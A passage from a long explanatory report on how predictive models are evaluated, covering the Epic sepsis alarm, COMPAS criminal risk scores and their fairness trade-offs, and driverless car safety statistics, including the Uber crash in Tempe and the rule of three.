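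The 60% also makes the alarm look more effective than it was. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases.

### One threshold does not fit every hospital

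The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A patient with a score of 20 would set off the alarm at Michigan but not at the other three sites. All four sites had retrained the model on their own records, so the same score came from a slightly different model at each one.

The patients also differed between hospitals. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is probably harder to predict, because these patients are often seriously ill for other reasons. The model did worse at the Michigan and Oregon sites, which were specialist centres with more complicated cases.

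Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Version 1 was especially exposed to it because Epic had fitted one formula to data from three health organisations and supplied it to everyone. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested version 1 in two public emergency departments in Houston. Counting only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, it caught 15% of cases, and 8% of its alarms were right. They think it did badly partly because their patients, mostly Hispanic or Black and on low incomes, differed from those Epic had used. They also defined sepsis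 differently from Epic, so we cannot tell from the results how much each difference contributed.

A single threshold can also work differently for different patients in the same hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without local retraining at three hospitals in the Boston area. A threshold of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69, but 35% among those under 34. It also gave false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis and for fewer than 1% of the younger ones.

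Each hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients, but a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases for a precise result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system for five and a half months. The two smallest had 102 sepsis cases between them. If an alarm caught 60% of 102 cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

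### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the results depend on the definition of sepsis. They applied three commonly used definitions to the same model scores from 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main purpose | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Judging hospitals' quality of care | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
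| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but at every threshold the alarms were right most often under Sepsis-3, which identifies sepsis in more than twice as many patients. A supplier and a critic could therefore both report correct figures for the same alarm and disagree about how good it is. Weather forecasters had a similar problem when two datasets disagreed about which days had broken heat records, but they could check thermometer readings. The nearest equivalent for sepsis is to have doctors review each patient's records, which takes too long for 200,000 visits.

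The Sepsis-3 definition also depends on what doctors do. A computer searching the records counts a patient as a case only if someone ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. If the alarm correctly identifies a patient with sepsis and nobody treats the infection, the records will show a false alarm.

Whichever definition a hospital uses, the score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. When they read the scores as percentages, the average gap between score and observed frequency (the expected calibration error, or ECE) was 5 percentage points under Sepsis-3. That is larger than the sepsis rate of 2.9%, and giving every patient a 2.9% risk would have produced no gap. Poor calibration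 matters little if the hospital only uses the score to trigger an alarm at a locally tested threshold, but a doctor who sees "60" on a screen may well take it for a percentage.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

A patient who stays for three days receives nearly 300 scores. Most studies reduce these to one score per patient by taking the highest score before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Suppose the alarm goes off repeatedly on a patient's first day, when nothing is wrong, and again on the third day, two hours before sepsis begins. An evaluation per patient counts this as one success and leaves out the false alarms that the nurse dealt with on the first day.

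Tuttle and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 31,951 hospital stays. For the per-patient evaluation, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if the patient did not develop sepsis. For the per-prediction evaluation, at each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

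| Method | AUROC | Alarms that were right | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient evaluation overstates the model's performance for two reasons. It excludes false alarms that patients with sepsis had more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had less time to have a false alarm, since half of them left within five hours, while the median stay for patients with sepsis was nearly seven days.

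Evaluating each prediction separately counts a correct warning ten hours ahead as false. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction, also with an eight-hour limit. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which probably explains some of the difference. The result also depends on how researchers combine predictions from different hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours may raise the AUROC just because the model gives higher scores early on.

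The right way to evaluate the alarm depends on how the hospital responds to it. If staff put a flagged patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, evaluating it per patient is reasonable. In the four-site study, staff would then need to assess four to eight alerts for each case of sepsis. If every alert calls a nurse to the bedside to look for sepsis in the next four hours, the number rises to 24 to 69.

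Many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off, to spare their staff repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones in the same patients. Muting could therefore make a model nearly useless even if it had passed its tests.

### Alarms that come after the doctor has acted

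An alarm is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment, but it can still count as a success. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much counting such alarms had raised version 1's measured performance. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of 77,582 stays at Michigan. In 85% of those cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then removed the later predictions in two stages.

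| Predictions included | AUROC | Cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before clinicians acted as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Of the alarms raised before clinicians had acted, 5% were right, about the same as if the hospital had picked patients at random. A hospital that checked only outcomes up to discharge would have seen an AUROC of 0.87. Version 1 used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so its predictions could draw on clinicians' own judgement. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, as suspecting that the model's data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Someone who inspected the list of inputs could have spotted this risk without waiting for outcomes.

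Version 2 does much better when predictions made after clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis are excluded. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03 at any site. Among the cases it caught, the alarm came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. Removing those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, but the share of alarms that were correct rose overall, which suggests that this cut-off also changed the mix of patients in the comparison.

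The formal onset of sepsis may come too late to serve as the target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues found a median warning of 3.4 hours before onset at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms. Such a warning counts as early, but it may come after a doctor would want to start treatment. Clinicians reading case histories for a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward, so the real difference could be smaller.

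### Alarms that change the outcome

Once staff respond to an alarm, its successes can look like errors. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis if there were no alarm. The alarm goes off for 60 of them and for 400 other patients, so 13% of its alarms are right. Doctors respond with early antibiotics, and in 20 of the 60 the treatment works before any organs fail. The records now show 80 cases of sepsis, of which the alarm caught 40, and the 20 patients it helped look like false alarms. Its measured sensitivity therefore drops from 60% to 50%, and the share of its alarms that appear to be right drops from 13% to 9%.

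An alarm can also appear right when it was wrong. It may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, and the patient then meets the Sepsis-3 definition. The same can happen with a low score. If it reassures staff and they never order cultures or antibiotics, the patient cannot count as a sepsis case, even if the patient has an infection and dies of it.

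Wong and colleagues tested a live alarm, so both kinds of error could have affected their results. They point out that the sepsis rate did not change when version 2 arrived and that the hospitals had already been responding to version 1. This makes a large distortion less likely, but the rate could also have stayed steady if the alarm prevented some cases and created a similar number. Dutta and Tuttle and their colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 in silent mode, in which the computer stores the scores without showing them to staff.

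Predictions do the most damage when doctors respond to a poor prognosis by giving less treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who warned about self-fulfilling prophecies, give the example of radiotherapy for terminal cancer. To spare patients the side effects, a hospital treats only those who are predicted by a model to live longer. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

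Invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Survival in the second group has halved, but the model's discrimination has improved, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

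A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But good calibration does not show that a model is helping either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider doctors who used to treat everyone alike and now treat according to a model. They prove that if the model's probabilities are correct both before and after that change, the change has made no difference to anyone's outcome. Requiring medical models to stay calibrated in use can therefore exclude those that change outcomes. For example, if a sepsis alarm predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients and the early treatment it prompts cuts the risk to 20%, the forecast is wrong because the alarm worked.

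A model that helps patients can lose discrimination, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this might help explain results like the 0.63 at Michigan in 2021. Accuracy figures alone cannot rule this out. But a poor model is the simpler explanation, given the sharp drop in performance that Kamran and colleagues found and the inclusion of antibiotic orders among the model's inputs.

Some self-fulfilling predictions leave no evidence of error. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, and nobody can find out whether the predictions were wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such an error can persist. Suppose a model gives people who have had stem-cell transplants less than a 10% chance of surviving lung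 failure, and a hospital therefore stops offering them ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will have no records from which to learn this.

### Trials that compare patients instead of predictions

Silent mode shows how well a model predicts when nobody responds to it, but not whether responding helps patients. A simple way to measure whether it helps is to compare deaths before and after a hospital switches the alarm on. One such study of an alert based on Epic's model found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital may also have started to detect milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alarm saved no one. For example, if 20 of 100 recognised patients died before and 20 of 150 die now, the rate has fallen from 20% to 13% with the same number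 of deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some caregivers at random and withholds it from others. Researchers then compare the patients' outcomes, which reflect both successful treatment and self-fulfilling harm, without needing to know which alarms were right. Randomising whole teams or wards also avoids asking a doctor to respond to an alarm for one patient and forget about it for the next.

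The SCREEN trial did this with 45 wards in five hospitals. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alarm was hidden from staff on every ward for the first two months. Every two months after that, it became visible on five more wards, chosen at random. In the fifth and sixth months, for example, ten wards had a visible alarm and 35 did not, so a general fall in deaths during those months would appear in both groups. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alarm kept running unseen on the other wards, so the researchers had a record of when it would have gone off.

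The trial needed about 65,000 patients and found that electronic screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days (Drugs.com, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*). Critical Care Reviews notes that even a small effect on deaths can matter across many hospitals, but that researchers must weigh it against harms such as complications from unnecessary antibiotics. The result shows that a sepsis alarm can save lives, but it is only indirect evidence about Epic's model, because SCREEN's alarm followed a simple rule based on a few bedside signs.

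Randomised evidence for machine-learning alarms is thinner. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies that compared AI advice in live use with ordinary care, four of them on sepsis. In a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis flag that also notified a pharmacist cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the flagged group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The pharmacist may have contributed as much as the model, so a hospital that installed only the flag might not get the same benefit. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those four was randomised.

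Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 saved lives. They say that running both versions silently side by side would have been ideal, but the hospitals already depended on the alarm for patient care and could not switch it off.

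## Criminal risk scores and the probability of one person's future

A judge cannot check a defendant's risk score the way a doctor can check a sepsis alarm by examining the patient, because the score concerns crimes that the defendant may or may not commit in the next few years. The best-known such score in the United States is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation services decide how to supervise and treat offenders.

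COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016) lists the topics of COMPAS's 137 questions, which include criminal history, age, employment, education, social life, drug use and beliefs. The program gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, any new crime and violent crime. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% risk.

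### A formula the defendant could not inspect

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS scored him as high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

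Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that he could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong input but could not find out how the program weighted the inputs. Nobody had yet finished a study of how well the scores predicted reoffending in Wisconsin, so the scores had not been fully checked against outcomes either.

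The court upheld the sentence unanimously. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS when they decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and what the terms of supervision should be. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report to a judge that contains the scores must carry these limits and five warnings:

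- The company has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

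These conditions are hard to enforce. A judge who decides that supervision would be unsafe will usually send the offender to prison, so a permitted use of the score can lead to the same result as a forbidden one. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this, but nobody can test that claim. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

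Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The lawyers could answer few questions about how it worked, and the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She also cited a study in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts could use a published formula without losing much accuracy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

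### Why both sides could be right about bias

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that they were biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) re-examined the data, which record whether 6,150 Black and white defendants reoffended within two years. ProPublica had counted any score above 4 as high risk. By that cutoff, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants among people who did not reoffend, and low risk about half as often among people who did.

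Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Other researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated by race. Chouldechova confirmed the figures on both sides and showed that they follow from each other. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

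Here p is the base rate of reoffending, and PPV is the precision, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it rates high risk. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

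Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and misses 40% of reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A designer could give the second group the same error rates as the first, but the tool would rate 280 non-reoffenders in that group as high risk along with 180 reoffenders. Precision in the group would drop to 39%, so a judge would have to read "high risk" differently depending on the defendant's race. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were the same for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive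 rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

When base rates differ, no threshold removes the conflict unless everyone the tool rates as high risk reoffends. Which measure to equalise is a value judgement that depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the invented example serve an average of 4.8 extra months in one group and 2.1 in the other. If the rating instead leads to help with drug treatment or finding a job, the same gap in error rates may do much less harm.

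Both sides in this dispute also relied on arrest records. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) point out that arrest rates often differ between groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce bias. Suppose 40% of each group commit a new crime, but police arrest three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated for arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

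### The reference class problem

If a better tool gave real probabilities and put one defendant's risk at 60%, nothing that defendant did could show the figure was wrong, as with a single rain forecast. The figure could be tested only by checking the records of everyone who received it.

Some researchers have tried to attach a margin of error to one person's risk. Their argument used a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76%. For a single deal, the researchers' formula gave a range of 12% to 99%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers this range meaningless because the player either wins or loses a single deal.

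The usual way to estimate one person's risk is to look at similar people. A 23-year-old man with a job and one earlier conviction belongs to several groups with different reoffending rates, which might be 60% for men under 25, 35% for men with jobs and 45% for men with one conviction. The data don't show which rate applies to him. Combining the three facts gives a narrower group with another rate, and adding his neighbourhood, friends and drug use narrows it further, until he is the only member. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference class problem. Dawid sees no reason to expect the rate to settle on one value as details accumulate. With complete information, it might even become 0% or 100%.

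Dawid therefore also tries the reverse, starting with a forecaster's probability for each person and testing those probabilities on groups. To pass, the forecaster must be calibrated in every subgroup that can be picked out using the information the forecaster had. If that information is only a person's category on a nine-level scale of violence risk, the forecaster passes by giving everyone in a category that category's actual reoffending rate. For richer information, Dawid proved in 1982 that any two forecasters who pass all such tests must come to agree as the number of cases grows without limit.

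As a definition of each person's correct probability, this has three weaknesses. A forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of people, including the defendant in court, and still pass in the long run. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass. The probabilities are also correct only relative to the stated information, as with all the irreducible uncertainty discussed so far. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He would still give some weight to a forecaster whose probabilities had passed many tests on real cases. He also suggests that the law could specify which characteristics to use, since forecasts based on a few simple facts are less informative but easier to check.

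### Equally accurate models that disagree

The same problem arises when designers choose between models that are equally accurate but make different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each. Four simple models are each right about 75 people, and no model of that type does better. But any two of them disagree about 50 people, and there is no one about whom all four agree.

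Marx and colleagues measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. They built their own models from the Broward County data, without using Northpointe's formula. The best linear model, which adds up points for facts such as age and earlier offences, was wrong about 32.7% of the people it was trained on. The researchers then searched all linear models with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. For 44% of people, at least one of these models reversed the best model's prediction. Switching to just one of them could change 17% of predictions. Across eight American datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. In the Broward County data on violent crime, this share was 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

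Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia, where prison staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. They built 78 points-based models from records of people released between 2010 and 2018, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and the prediction for the other 30% or so depended on the choice of model. Most of that second group were close to the cut-off between low and high risk.

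The two results are hard to compare because the share depends on how thoroughly researchers search for rival models. When Marx and colleagues examined only 1,100 models from a standard statistical routine, the 44% fell to 10%. Singh and Castillo did not examine every possible model either, so their 30% may be too low. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score, and they selected models with similar error rates across groups. These restrictions probably reduced the disagreement.

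Counting reversed predictions can exaggerate how much competing models disagree, since a change from 49% to 51% reverses a prediction if the cut-off is 50%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore proposes reporting the range of probabilities that the models give each person. A judge could treat a defendant with a range of 48% to 52% differently from one with a range of 20% to 70%.

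### Testing a model on many groups at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a practical version of Dawid's test. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. If the list includes women, people under 25 and women under 25, the model meets the requirement only if about 60% of the women under 25 to whom it assigns a 60% risk reoffend, and the same holds for the other groups and probabilities.

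Multicalibration's guarantee does not cover groups missing from the list, and small groups are hard to check. In Singh and Castillo's full dataset, only 655 of the 17,542 releases were of women. If those 655 were spread evenly over ten levels of risk, each level would have about 65, and the margin of error for a 60% risk would be 12 percentage points either way. Multicalibration also does not resolve the conflict over COMPAS, since a score that is calibrated for both races still produces unequal error rates when the base rates differ.

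Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define a more general test. An auditor receives the file of a randomly chosen person together with an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss, weighted by the model's probability for that person. The auditor has to tell which. The model passes if, for every auditor in a specified class,

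|P(answers "real" when it is real) − P(answers "real" when it is simulated)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Suppose a model gives everyone a 40% risk, but 70% of people under 25 reoffend. An auditor who answers "real" whenever the file shows a reoffender under 25 will do so more often with real outcomes than with simulated ones, so the model fails.

The test becomes stricter as the auditor gets more access. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only people's files and outcomes. The second level adds the model's probability for each person in the sample, and passing there is essentially the same as multicalibration for a matching list of groups. At the third level, the auditor can ask the model about anyone, including invented people, and at the highest level can also read its code. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, that models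 need to be far more complex to pass at the top two levels. A model's past predictions may therefore look faultless even though an auditor who could question the model would find it flawed. The researchers regard this as the first scientific support for the argument that auditors of risk scores need such access. Loomis had much less access, since he saw only his own scores.

A model can pass the auditors' tests without giving anyone's true probability of reoffending, if such a probability exists. Suppose half of all defendants are certain to reoffend and half are certain not to, but no auditor in the class can tell the two groups apart. A model that gives everyone a 50% risk passes, although that figure is wrong for every defendant. Whether a model passes also depends on which auditors the class includes, and someone may later think of a better test.

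### Reconciling two models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents a procedure that two parties who accept the same data can use to reconcile conflicting models.

1. Find the people for whom the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount ε.
2. Divide them into those to whom model 1 gives the higher probability and those to whom model 2 does.
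3. In each of these groups, compare both models' average probability with the share of people who reoffended.
4. Take the model and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's probabilities for the group by the size of the error.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε for only a small share of people.

Suppose the models disagree about 200 of 1,000 people. Model 1 gives each of them a 70% risk of reoffending, model 2 gives each a 40% risk, and 90 of them (45%) reoffend. Model 1 is off by 25 points, so the procedure lowers its predictions for these people to 45%. This improves its Brier score by 0.25², or 0.0625, for the 200 people and by 0.0125 for all 1,000. The models now differ by only 5 points on the 200 people.

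Such a correction is always available while the models disagree substantially. If they differ by more than ε for a share α of people, one of the two groups in step 2 contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' averages in that group are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is wrong by ε/2 or more. Correcting it improves that model's Brier score by at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

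The process must end because a Brier score cannot fall below zero. Roth and colleagues prove that the process also works with a moderately sized sample, however complicated the models are.

Multiplicity still appears in real datasets because designers limit themselves to one type of model, such as a short list of points to add up. A reconciled model may not be of that type, so a court might have to give up a formula that a defendant can check by hand. To challenge a score in this way, a defendant would also need a rival model, as well as the tool's predictions for many other people and those people's outcomes. COMPAS's secrecy is only one of the obstacles to making such a challenge.

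Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct. Two models that both give everyone a 50% risk already agree, even if a third model could predict much better. If two models are trained on biased arrest records, the procedure will make them agree on the risk of arrest, but both may be wrong about the risk of crime.

### People about whom the models still disagree

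Some disagreement remains after any finite amount of data. Roth and colleagues imagine someone called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people for whom two reconciled models still give different probabilities. Kasey's true risk remains unknown. But because there are few such cases, a court could feasibly send them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. Models that agree closely can still lead to different decisions, since 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

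Singh and Castillo tested the more favourable option by giving each person the lowest risk from any of their 78 models. Compared with the single models they had started their search from, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as high risk from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, it would wrongly rate about 200 fewer as high risk and miss about 77 more who reoffended. RisCanvi missed 84% of reoffenders but wrongly rated only 5% of non-reoffenders as high risk.

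The average of the success rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders hardly changed, at 70.6% compared with 70.0%, so the policy mainly exchanged one kind of error for another. Raising the threshold of a single model might have had a similar effect. Singh and Castillo prefer their policy because, when equally good models disagree, it follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They acknowledge that missing more reoffenders harms public safety.

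## Driverless cars and the counting of rare failures

Reoffending is common enough that researchers can compare a risk score with thousands of outcomes. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet of driverless cars can drive for years before researchers can tell whether it is safer than human drivers. Meanwhile, each car must predict what the objects around it are and where they will go next, and act on those predictions within seconds.

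### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had logged its software's calculations, so the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual behaviour of that class and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions.

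| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
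| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving sideways into the car's lane, however the software classified her. But the software discarded those positions, so when it was uncertain what she was, it also could not predict where she was going.

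This left too little room to stop. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car, travelling at about 45 mph, needed some 42 metres to stop. It was nearly 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first classified her as a bicycle, but only about 22 metres away when the software first predicted a collision.

When avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. Its engineers were weighing the risk of needless braking against the risk of not braking for a real hazard, and they relied on the human operator to prevent the second, worse error. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been streaming a television show and looking down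 for most of the last six seconds. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### The rule of three

Uber's test cars had driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. To see how little a clean record of that length shows, suppose a failure has probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures is

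(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if no failure has occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 50,000 runs, or 560,000 miles, without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is about 540 per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the rate for human drivers. The operators could also take over, so the record was even weaker evidence about the software alone. An engineer could have learned from the design, without any road testing, that the software discarded earlier positions.

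Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so newer figures would lower these distances somewhat.

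Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, we would expect about 43.6 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with 54.5 at the human rate. The fleet's count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √43.6, or 6.6, so the difference of 10.9 is 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. But the actual count is about as likely to be above 43.6 as below it, so the fleet would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock's approach gives about 11 billion miles.

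Large improvements are easier to show. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles and have a 55% chance of none.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance there. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

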